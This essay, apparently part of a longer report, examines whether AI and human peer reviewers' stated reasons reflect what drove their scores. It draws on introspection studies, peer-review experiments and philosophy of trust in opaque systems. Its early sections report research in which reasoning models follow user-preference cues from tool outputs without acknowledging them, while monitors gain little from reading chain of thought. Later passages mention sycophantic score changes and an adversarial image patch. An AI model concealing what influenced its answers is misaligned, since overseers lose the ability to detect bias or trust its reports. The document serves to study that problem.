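Research agents get much of their material through tools, such as search engines that return abstracts, databases that return tables, and software that extracts text from PDFs. In the usual hint test, by contrast, the hint is in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters.

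Gema and colleagues' evaluation, FACE-Eval, contains 5,000 prompts. Each poses a question on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and includes a cue to what the user thinks. The cue is worded identically whether it appears in the user's message or in a tool's output. It either summarises the user's preference or consists of raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer that preference. The researchers used only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

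They also set a stricter standard than the usual test. The chain of thought had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user, because it could otherwise mention the user's view once and then argue for it throughout without disclosing that decision. To measure how much goes unreported, they multiplied the share of answers that followed the cue by the share of those that did not state the decision. If half of all answers follow the cue and 60% of those state the decision, the result is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

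All 15 open-weight models were less likely to state that they had followed the cue when it came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for one of the OLMo models. The OLMo models seldom followed cues from tools, however, so the share of all answers that followed the cue without acknowledging it is more informative. That share was higher for tool output in every model, by 3 to 21 points. In most comparisons, models also left raw material unacknowledged more often than an explicit summary.

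Asking the models to be more open did not solve the problem. One version of the instructions told them to name the source of each piece of relevant information and explain how it had shaped the answer. With these instructions, the gap in openness between cues in user messages and cues from tools narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in user messages. Warning the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects.

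A monitor could detect some of the unreported influence, but reading the models' reasoning helped it little. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts from eight of the models and measured how well it separated answers that had adopted the user's preference from those that had not. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seeing the chain of thought raised its score by 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message and by no detectable amount for cues from tools. An older monitor, GPT-4o-mini, did worse overall but gained slightly from the reasoning in both cases.

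FACE-Eval does not reproduce scientific work. The experimenters wrote the tool call, and the cues concerned the user's preferences, not the quality of evidence. The absolute rates also depend on the judge, since a second judge found more acknowledgement in every model, though the main pattern remained. Even so, an agent that assesses a paper may receive the authors' affiliations, an overconfident abstract and other people's opinions of the work through tools. If these affect its verdict as the cues in FACE-Eval did, its chain of thought will be least informative about the influence of tool results, which supply most of its material.

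### Who can read the reasoning

Outsiders can run such tests only on models whose reasoning they can see, which excludes most of the leading commercial ones.

| Models | Reasoning that a customer or user can read | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | A summary, on request | OpenAI's developer guide |
| Claude 4 series | A summary | Anthropic's documentation; Guan and colleagues |
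| Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | A summary | Guan and colleagues, December 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking | Full text | Guan and colleagues, December 2025 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Full text | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Open-weight models in FACE-Eval, including DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS | Full text | Gema and colleagues |

Providers change these arrangements, so a journal should check the documentation for the exact model it uses. The choice of model can matter more than the choice of company. OpenAI, for example, withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models but publishes GPT-OSS, whose reasoning anyone can read and save.

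Published tests are also less useful to an editor when the full reasoning is withheld. OpenAI evaluated the monitorability of GPT-5 Thinking using the full reasoning, but an editor sees only a summary. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of the relevant chains of thought mentioned the cue that affected the answer, and the summary kept that mention in 70% of those cases, the editor would read about the cue only 42% of the time.

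### The score of 4 and its two paragraphs

The reasons a model gives for a review score are harder to trust than its written reasoning on METR's mathematics problems. A model can recognise a university's name without writing anything down, and it can arrive at a score of 4 without a long derivation. There is also no missing proof to alert a monitor, because almost any manuscript has weaknesses that would support a low score. Monitors did badly on Scruples, which is probably the closest comparison among OpenAI's evaluations because the model also makes a judgement from a written account, in that case about somebody's conduct.

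Finding no sign of favouritism in the two paragraphs should reassure the editor only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reviews 1,000 manuscripts and the authors' university affects the score of 100. The model's written reasons mention the university in 30 of those 100 reviews and in 5 of the other 900. That leaves 965 reviews that don't mention it, and in 70 of them it affected the score. An editor who finds no mention of the university should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that it affected the score from 10% to about 7%.

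A mention of the university is more informative. In the same example, the university affected the score in 30 of the 35 reviews that mention it, so an editor who sees a mention has good reason to set the score aside. Real rates will differ, and if a model mentioned every author's university, the mentions would not help an editor tell which scores were affected.

The editor could also ask the model whether the university influenced its score. OpenAI found that such follow-up questions helped monitors, but less so when the monitor could read the new answer but not the new reasoning. An editor whose journal uses a hosted model can usually read only the answer. She might instead have the model reason for longer before it gives a score. In FACE-Eval, this reduced unreported influence in OpenAI's open-weight models but had little effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling.

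The two paragraphs are still useful as statements about the manuscript, since the editor can check both objections against it. Without a counterfactual test, she should not tell the author that the paper received a 4 because of the sample size. If she has checked the sample size and agrees that it is too small, she can give that as her own reason for rejecting the paper.

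## Do human reviewers give a better account of their judgements?

If the model's two paragraphs are a poor guide to why the paper got a 4, the author might reasonably ask for a human reviewer, who can say what she was thinking. Her account helps only if people know what led them to a judgement, and psychologists have doubted this since the 1970s. In their experiments, much as in the hint test, they introduce a cause and then check whether people mention it.

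### Stockings, accents and swapped photographs

In a classic study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it. A larger study, with 378 people and four different nightgowns, also found a preference for items on the right.

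In another of their experiments, which is closer to reviewing, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. He behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who disliked him said his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. A reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion and then finds its sample too small could sincerely make the same mistake.

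Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a judgement. The answer is right only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. In one study, students said that a passage had increased the emotional effect of a story, although removing it made no detectable difference. Students who had read the story without the passage predicted that it would have almost exactly the same effect, so an outsider could have guessed everything the readers reported.

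These experiments don't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They also show an influence only across a group, since some of the people who picked the stockings on the right would have picked them anyway.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals explaining choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when those they reported in an interview afterwards are included.

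Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Raters who didn't know which reports were about swapped faces found those reports just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had picked, so their original choice still affected their explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, compared the wording of reports from another 80 people and again found very few differences between the two kinds.

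This resembles a language model that justifies a score of 7 after somebody has changed its score from 4. But the participants chose between strangers' faces, often within seconds, and had nothing at stake. A reviewer who has spent an afternoon on a manuscript would probably notice if somebody changed her "reject" to "accept", though she might be less likely to notice that the university named on the title page had influenced her judgement.

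### What the critics accept

The psychologist Peter White, whom the 2006 paper quotes, objected that Nisbett and Wilson's claim was untestable as stated. People can report accurately by guessing well, so accuracy does not show whether they have any access to their own mental processes. His objection concerns how to explain the shoppers' errors about the stockings, not whether they made them.

A more recent critique, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper may know how she compared the stockings without knowing what influenced the comparison. That may be an adequate philosophical defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the researcher whose manuscript was rejected, who wants to know if a university's name lowered her score.

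*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can accurately report how they make choices. In three of its studies, with about 300 people each, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of its kitchen. Participants then said how much weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies on homes and 0.57 in the one on films.

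About half of the participants in the studies on homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations remained high without them (0.75 and 0.82). The researchers also showed the choices to other people and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. The participants did better than these observers, so they were probably not just inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

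The two sets of findings can be reconciled because the studies asked about different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues gave participants a list of attributes, all sensible things to care about, and asked about those. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that nobody would think relevant. A journal's review form is more like the list of attributes. A reviewer can probably tell the editor that the methods mattered more to her than the novelty, and be roughly right, but the editor has much less reason to believe her if she says that the authors' reputation played no part.

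### Two committees for the same papers

When reviewers explain their judgements, they also tend to leave out how severe they are compared with other reviewers, which they may have no way of knowing. Experiments in which several people judge the same work show how much these differences matter.

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS gave 166 submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues repeat the more familiar figure of 57% in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025). That figure appears to assume that the committees accepted the planned 22.5% of papers, but they accepted about 26%.

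NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed on 23% of them, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the process had been rerun. Two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%, so review was clearly better than a lottery, though the margin was modest. Much of the disagreement probably concerned papers near the borderline. Cortes and Lawrence also found that reviewers' scores for papers accepted in 2014 did not correlate with later citations, while scores for rejected papers did.

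Grant reviewers did worse in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement about quality. On average, two ratings of the same application were no closer than two ratings of different ones. All of these projects eventually won funding, which makes agreement harder to find because there were few bad proposals to agree about. But the reviewers also differed in how they converted strengths and weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers could list similar weaknesses and give different scores, and nothing in either critique would explain the difference.

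Reviewers also miss a lot. Schroter and colleagues, in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), sent papers with nine major planted errors to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On the first paper, the reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine. Training made little difference: the averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Some reviewers may have noticed more than they wrote down, since two fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper. Even so, an author who reads such a report learns only some of what was wrong with her paper. (AAAI's organisers planted errors to test their AI reviewer too, but the errors and papers were different, so the detection rates can't be compared.)

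### How AI scores compare

Human scores are noisy, so a fair test of an AI reviewer is whether it agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Just Ask the Model*, using evaluations from The Unjournal, which pays experts to assess working papers in economics and social science. The experts rate each paper from 0 to 100 relative to recent serious research in its area. GPT-5 Pro assessed 45 of the same papers, using a single prompt and the same criteria.

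The researchers measured how similarly two raters ranked the papers, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two human experts scored 0.43. GPT-5 Pro scored 0.52 against the average of the human ratings, but averaging removes some of the noise in those ratings, which raises the model's score. Correcting for this lowered its score to 0.44, almost the same as that of the two experts.

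That match may be partly luck. The human figure comes from only 37 papers, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.66, and a chart in the same paper gives 0.38 instead. The ratings also differed in ways that the correlation does not show. GPT-5 Pro gave higher ratings, averaging 80.6 against 74.2, and it rated very good and very bad papers closer to the middle. Some pairs of human experts were 30 to 40 points apart on the same paper. On openness of data and methods, human experts showed no agreement, and on average the model rated papers 17 points lower than they did.

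In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The submissions were split equally between rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers chosen for talks, a smaller and more prestigious group. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, with medians of 6 for accepted and 4 for rejected papers from GPT-5.4 and Claude, and 8 and 6 from Gemini, which was more lenient. Their scores did not distinguish talks from posters, but the human ratings did, with medians of 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters.

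The comparison favours the humans, because their ratings helped determine which papers got talks. It may also favour the models, because the researchers had to remove the decisions from the PDFs, which suggests that the models read final versions of the accepted papers, already revised after human review. The published test statistics also fit a sample of about 150 papers better than one of 300. If 150 is right, a randomly chosen accepted paper scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one about 79% of the time with GPT-5.4, 75% with Claude, 69% with Gemini and 92% with the human reviewers, counting ties as half. The broad pattern is plausible with either sample size, but the exact strength of the effect is uncertain.

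In an older comparison, Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. For every possible score, they gave it an example paper whose human reviewers had all agreed on that score. The model still overrated papers that humans had rated poorly, but its scores were closer to theirs on papers they had rated well.

### The same score for different reasons

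Such correlations don't show that a model which scores papers like an expert uses the same criteria as the expert.

Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts, and 50 have a sound design. Of the sound manuscripts, 40 are well written, as are 10 of the unsound ones. One reviewer judges only the design and accepts the 50 sound manuscripts. Another judges only the prose and accepts the 50 well-written ones. They agree on 80 of the 100 manuscripts, which would impress most editors, although their reasons are entirely different. The second reviewer is wrong about the other 20. If authors then use language models to polish everything they submit, the second reviewer accepts all 100 manuscripts and the two agree on only 50, although neither has changed how they work.

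The written criticisms give some evidence that human and AI reviewers focus on different things. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that the models' reviews criticised missing comparisons with earlier methods more often, while human reviews criticised computing costs more often. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, human reviews emphasised novelty and clear presentation, while GPT-5-mini's emphasised empirical rigour and technical implementation. Klotzbücher and colleagues compared the main issues that GPT-5.2 Pro and human experts raised on 14 papers and found that the overlap varied widely from paper to paper, but they used GPT-5.2 Pro itself to judge which issues matched.

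Two human reviewers do not give many of the same reasons either. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31% for *Nature* journals and 39% for ICLR, about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlapped. All of these studies compare stated reasons, which for both people and models may differ from what produced the score. If a model and a person both give a paper a 4, the editor has some further evidence that the paper is weak, but no evidence that the sample of 40 patients was responsible for either score.

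### Answering for a review

Even if the human reviewer knows no better than the model why she gave a 4, her reasons, unlike the model's, commit her to a standard. For example, if she writes that 40 patients are too few but praised a trial with 30 last month, the editor can ask her what the difference is. If the author shows that 40 is enough to detect the effect, she has to find a flaw in the calculation, change her recommendation or look unreasonable. This is true whether or not the sample size caused her to give the 4.

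The case for a human reviewer does depend on her circumstances. The editor knows who she is and can expect a reply. If she is careless or unfair, the editor may stop inviting her and colleagues may hear of it. She will also probably hold much the same view next month, so somebody can put a new argument to the person who made the judgement. Bhardwaj (2026) makes this case in *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review*, arguing that human reviewers, for all their biases, can "be questioned and persuaded". He also asks whether the editor, the publisher or the vendor is responsible when a machine's output decides what happens to a manuscript.

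Having to justify a judgement does not always improve it. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that accountability makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under specific conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience must also be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how they reached their decision, and entitled to ask about it. People tend to adopt their audience's views if they know them, and to defend opinions they have already committed themselves to.

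Peer review meets some of these conditions. Reviewers know from the start that an informed editor will read their report, and they usually don't know the editor's opinion of the paper. But they see the author's rebuttal only after they have put a score in writing. By Lerner and Tetlock's account, the rebuttal is then as likely to make them defend that score better as to make them reconsider it. A journal could instead ask reviewers for questions first and scores after the author has answered.

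Most journals also keep reviewers' names from authors, which removes part of what makes a human reviewer accountable.

| | Signed review | Anonymous review | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known person | Known to the author and editor | Known to the editor only | Nobody, unless someone adopts the review |
| Duty to reply | If the journal insists | If the journal insists, through the editor | Answers any message, but has no duties |
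| Consequences | Reputation and future invitations | Only those the editor imposes | None for the model; the vendor may lose a customer |
| Stable view | Usually | Usually, if the editor can reach the same reviewer | Depends on saved text, instructions and model version |

Anonymity protects junior researchers who may not dare to criticise senior ones under their own names. But it means that an ordinary review depends almost entirely on the editor to hold the reviewer to account. If the editor forwards reports without reading them and never follows up complaints, an anonymous human reviewer is not much easier to hold to account than a model.

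Public evaluations don't guarantee an exchange between reviewers and authors either. Klotzbücher and colleagues tracked 57 of The Unjournal's evaluations. They found formal written responses from authors in 16 cases and clear evidence of substantial revision in at least five. Some of the other authors may have found the criticism unconvincing or had no time to respond.

### A rebuttal to a model

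Of the four rows in the table, the reply is the one a model comes closest to supplying. The researcher whose paper was rejected could write that her power calculation is in the appendix. Within a minute, the model could reread the appendix, check the arithmetic, withdraw the objection and raise its score to 6, with no pride to protect. Many authors would prefer that to hearing nothing for three months.

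It is hard to tell whether the calculation changed the score or the model simply gave way to an author who disagreed. Zhu and colleagues note earlier research showing that language models tend to give overly positive responses to users. An editor could test for this by running two copies of the conversation from the same point, sending the real rebuttal to one and a confident but worthless rebuttal to the other. If both scores rise to 6, the concession is not evidence that the real rebuttal was sound. Human reviewers might also fail this test, though the research on accountability suggests that they would more often err by refusing to change their scores.

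With a saved conversation and the same model version, the editor can return the model to the exact state in which it gave its 4, which she can't do with a person. But Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's ratings were highly sensitive to how the instructions described the reviewer's stance. If a request for a "strict" review gives a 4 and a request for a "balanced" one gives a 6, the editor can't easily tell which is the model's view. A human reviewer also responds to instructions, but she can tell the editor that she would have been kinder if she hadn't been asked to be strict.

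A rebuttal exchange cannot impose consequences on a reviewer. Telling a model that someone will examine its work is not an obvious substitute, since such warnings had little effect in FACE-Eval. AAAI relied on people, who could answer authors, but this meant that authors could not correct the AI review itself.

### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

Philosophers disagree about whether it is fair to demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a person. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), argue that it usually isn't, because critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent people are. A judge justifies a sentence by citing facts, beliefs and aims, not by describing her neurons. Daniel Dennett calls this explanation from the "intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues think algorithmic decisions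 should be explained in the same way, and that rules demanding an account of a system's inner architecture may require more than is necessary or useful.

The experiments on stockings and photographs support their premise. Their standard is harder to apply to today's language models, because a model can explain any score in terms of facts and aims. The two paragraphs about the 40 patients already take this form. An editor can later hold a reviewer to the explanation she gives, but a model's explanation can be used this way only if someone adopts it as their own.

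In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They apply this argument to automated transport. More transparency might be needed there because thousands of driverless cars may run the same software, whereas a human driver's reasons concern only that driver. When a driverless car causes a crash, engineers need to know which part of the software failed.

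A bias in an AI reviewer can likewise affect every paper it reviews. A human reviewer who is unreasonably biased against small samples harms only the few papers she receives, and the next reviewer will probably have a different bias. If AAAI's system had such a bias, every paper it reviewed would have been exposed to it, and a second run would not have provided an independent opinion. Switching to another company's model may not solve this either, since all three models in the ICLR comparison tended to criticise papers for missing comparisons.

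On the other hand, a fault in a shared system needs correcting only once, whereas training hundreds of *BMJ* reviewers barely improved their detection of errors. Faults are also far easier to look for in a model. An editor can give it the same manuscript as often as she likes, changing only the university on the title page, whereas a human reviewer would remember the manuscript. Zerilli and colleagues could accept such tests without giving up their position, since the tests examine what the system does and require no account of its architecture.

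Given the human evidence, an editor who dismisses the model's two paragraphs because nobody can show that they caused its score of 4 would have to dismiss most referees' reports for the same reason. She can still require a named person to take responsibility for the model's review, as she would if a referee had a student write a report.

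## Can a conclusion be trusted without knowing how it was reached?

A person who signs a model's review still has to decide whether to believe it, even though she can't follow how the model reached its verdict. Philosophers discussed this problem long before language models existed, because researchers constantly rely on results whose basis they have never examined.

### Ninety-nine authors

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) discusses a physics paper of three and a half pages with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and improving a particle accelerator, and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then searched the pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated the 47 they were looking for. Nobody could have done this work alone, and many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number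 in the paper.

Hardwig thinks it is rational to rely on evidence that someone else has, which he calls epistemic dependence. If A has evidence for a claim, and B has good reasons to believe that A has it, then B has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B has not seen the evidence and could not understand it. Someone who insisted on checking everything himself would end up with cruder and less well-tested beliefs.

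But B's reasons support only her reliance on A and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. If ten people believe a result because an eleventh told them, there is still only one person's evidence, so a chain of such appeals has to end with someone who has the evidence. B can raise objections, but only people with A's expertise can judge them. B can refuse to defer if she has reason to think A is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. She can also ask other experts about A, but then she depends on them too.

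An editor who accepts a statistician's report without following the mathematics is in B's position. She has reasons to think he did the necessary work and would not lie to her. If a language model wrote the report, it is much less clear what would give her similar reasons, or whether anybody has the evidence behind its score of 4.

### Opaque to every user

In the physics collaboration, somebody understood each part of the work, and the others could ask that person about it, whereas a computer simulation has parts that nobody has examined. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that matter for whether to believe the result. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know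 them all. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand such fast and complex computations.

The elements that count as relevant depend partly on the person. Humphreys notes that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Mathematicians can also remove some opacity, for instance by finding an exact solution to an equation that previously required a simulation.

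A language model is harder to follow than most simulations. A review of Humphreys's earlier book *Extending Ourselves*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives two sources of opacity: the computation may be too fast to follow, or there may be no explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs. A weather simulation is too fast to follow, but each step applies equations that somebody chose and can defend. A language model's arithmetic is also explicit, but nobody chose a rule for turning manuscripts into scores.

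### The espresso machine

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that a process can give us knowledge even if it is opaque. They draw on reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They also borrow his example of a coffee machine, which most people use without understanding how it works. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso today, its next cup will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from an unreliable machine gives no such assurance. Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. They restrict their argument to simulations but expect much of it to hold for other uses of computers, given suitable methods of establishing reliability.

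They recognise that scientists can't simply declare a process reliable, and list four sources of evidence:

- **Verification and validation:** Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the intended mathematical model. Validation establishes how well that model represents the world for the intended use.
- **Robustness analysis:** Researchers look for results that several differently built models have in common. One example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represents individual people and another that represents populations linked by travel.
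- **Track record:** Earlier successes and failures show how far users can rely on the method.
- **Expert knowledge:** This is the weakest source, because one expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

These sources must also be reliable. A simulation that needs random numbers is unreliable if its random-number generator is faulty, even if the rest of the program was written carefully. Durán and Formanek therefore require a chain of reliable processes behind each result, but they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

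For the journal, verification would include checking that the software passes the whole manuscript to the model. Validation would mean comparing the model's verdicts with correct answers obtained another way. Robustness analysis would be harder, since models from different companies may share faults.

### Right 95 times in 100

Suppose a journal validates a tool that judges whether a study's sample is large enough. The journal collects 1,000 papers for which statisticians have already settled the answer. Forty of the papers are about rare diseases, where a small sample may be the largest researchers can get.

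| | Ordinary papers (960) | Rare diseases (40) | All papers (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version: correct | 940 (98%) | 10 (25%) | 950 (95%) |
| New version: correct | 955 (99%) | 5 (12.5%) | 960 (96%) |

The current version is right 95% of the time overall but wrong 75% of the time on papers about rare diseases, so the editor would do better to reverse its verdict on those papers. If the author with the 40 patients studies a rare disease, 95% is the wrong figure to quote to her, even though it is accurate across all papers.

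Reliabilists have to decide which process they are talking about, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. The process behind the verdict on her paper could be described as "this tool", "this tool judging clinical trials" or "this tool judging trials in rare diseases", and each description has a different success rate. The narrowest description seems the most relevant, but it leaves the fewest cases from which to estimate a rate. If the journal keeps narrowing the description, it reaches a class that contains only her paper and has no track record.

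High overall accuracy may also result mostly from the choice of test cases. If 5% of the papers in a test have a serious flaw, a program that calls every paper sound is right 95% of the time and misses every flaw. The AAAI organisers avoided this problem by planting errors, but a model wrote those errors, so their system may not detect researchers' mistakes at the same rate.

The tool's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the tool. Suppose the journal announces a special issue, and rare diseases make up 300 of the next 1,000 papers. If the tool performs as before within each group, it will judge about 685 of the 700 ordinary papers correctly and 75 of the 300 on rare diseases. Its overall accuracy will drop from 95% to 76%. Durán and Formanek say only that a reliable process will very likely be reliable again in a similar situation, all else being equal. Their theory therefore does not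 imply that accuracy will stay at 95%, and the editor still has to find out whether the situation is similar.

Goldman's coffee drinker also keeps the same machine, whereas a vendor can replace an AI model overnight. The journal's validation then applies to a tool it no longer has. In the table, the new version is more accurate overall but gets only half as many rare-disease papers right. An announcement that accuracy had risen to 96% would be true, but it would give the editor no reason to look for the 35 mistakes. To find them, she would have to run the new version on the old test cases and check each group separately.

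### Who answers for the tool

Even a well-tested tool may not be enough for science. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists have to trust as well as rely on one another. She follows the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom someone you trust can betray you rather than merely disappoint you, as a thing you rely on can. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, so they need those colleagues to be honest, follow accepted procedures and answer for what they did.

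Trust in instruments has traditionally rested on trust in the people who understand them. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers, and a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust somebody who does. Koskinen argues that this isn't possible with essentially opaque AI systems, because even their developers can't fully grasp how they reach their results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them. This matters most where a system's output involves value judgements. A program that looks for tumours, for example, has to balance missed cases against false alarms. A colleague who sorted the images could defend the balance she chose, but a developer may not be able to say exactly where a trained classifier draws the line.

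Koskinen illustrates how strange the failures can be with an experiment by Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label a picture as a toaster whatever else it showed. Somebody will notice if a seagull is labelled a toaster, but Koskinen worries about equally bad errors that are less obvious. She accepts that Durán and Formanek describe current practice well, but objects that they leave out agency and responsibility.

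In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) argues that Koskinen sets too high a standard for taking responsibility. Parents take responsibility for a three-year-old's behaviour without understanding what goes on in his brain. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters proposes that a person can take responsibility for a system if she can design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and its processing follows accepted procedures. He also warns that Koskinen's view gives companies an excuse not to answer for opaque products.

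Peters adds that scientists can often replace an opaque model with a transparent one that performs just as well. His evidence concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and blood pressures. It gives an editor little reason to expect that a transparent model could read manuscripts as well as an opaque one.

Koskinen replied that developers may well be morally or legally responsible for their tools, but that science also needs somebody who can explain the criteria behind a classification on request. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters responds by imagining a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and justifies the diagnosis by pointing to the plaques, describing her training and citing her record of accurate diagnoses. Peters argues that this is a strong public justification, although nobody can inspect her thinking directly,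 and that an AI system with suitable explanation software could in principle offer something similar. He does not think that reliability alone is enough. Developers would also have to work with scientific experts and test whether the explanations identify features that affect the output, for instance by masking those features. He also holds that trust comes in degrees and may be somewhat lower for research that uses opaque AI.

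Two of the neuroradiologist's three reasons, her training and her record, are reasons to rely on her, in Hardwig's sense. The third, the plaques, is evidence about the patient, and a colleague who distrusts her can look at the same scan. Software that highlights part of an image may correctly identify what led a model to its answer, but that part of the image might have nothing to do with the disease. Koskinen is right that an account of the model's processing doesn't by itself justify the conclusion. But if the highlighted region does contain plaques, a doctor can use them as evidence however the program found them.

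Peters is more convincing on responsibility than on explaining value judgements. The owner of a screening tool can measure its errors, set limits on its use and answer complaints without understanding its weights. But the owner may still be unable to tell a critic why the tool treats one borderline case differently from another.

Other philosophers think science can do without trust of Koskinen's kind, at least in some cases. *Of opaque oracles* argues this from the example of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. AlphaFold2 had an unusually good test in CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its developers could not have fitted it to the unpublished answers, and in 2020 it did far better than its competitors.

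Laboratories have not tested most of AlphaFold's later predictions individually. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), sets out three claims that cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they can be derived from established scientific principles; and scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. She rejects the third. She argues that AlphaFold uses implicit principles that count as scientific knowledge even though they are opaque to humans, provided that the scientific community uses them properly. Hardwig had already suggested that a community might know something that none of its members knows. Zakharova goes further by allowing for knowledge that no member could state.

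### Proposals and exclusions

The argument about trust matters less when nobody has to rely on the model's output alone. In 2023 the philosopher Eamon Duede argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opacity does no harm if a model only proposes an idea and researchers then justify it by other means. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, where somebody comes up with a hypothesis, from the context of justification, where scientists assess the evidence for it. A good hypothesis can come from a dream or a mistake. Koskinen and Peters both accept Duede's argument, and Koskinen says her own worries concern only justification.

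In knot theory, for example, researchers at DeepMind and mathematicians at Oxford trained a neural network in 2021 to predict one property of a knot from others, then examined which properties the predictions depended on. The answer suggested a formula to the mathematicians. They constructed counterexamples to their first version, but proved a modified one. Readers can check the proof without knowing anything about the network.

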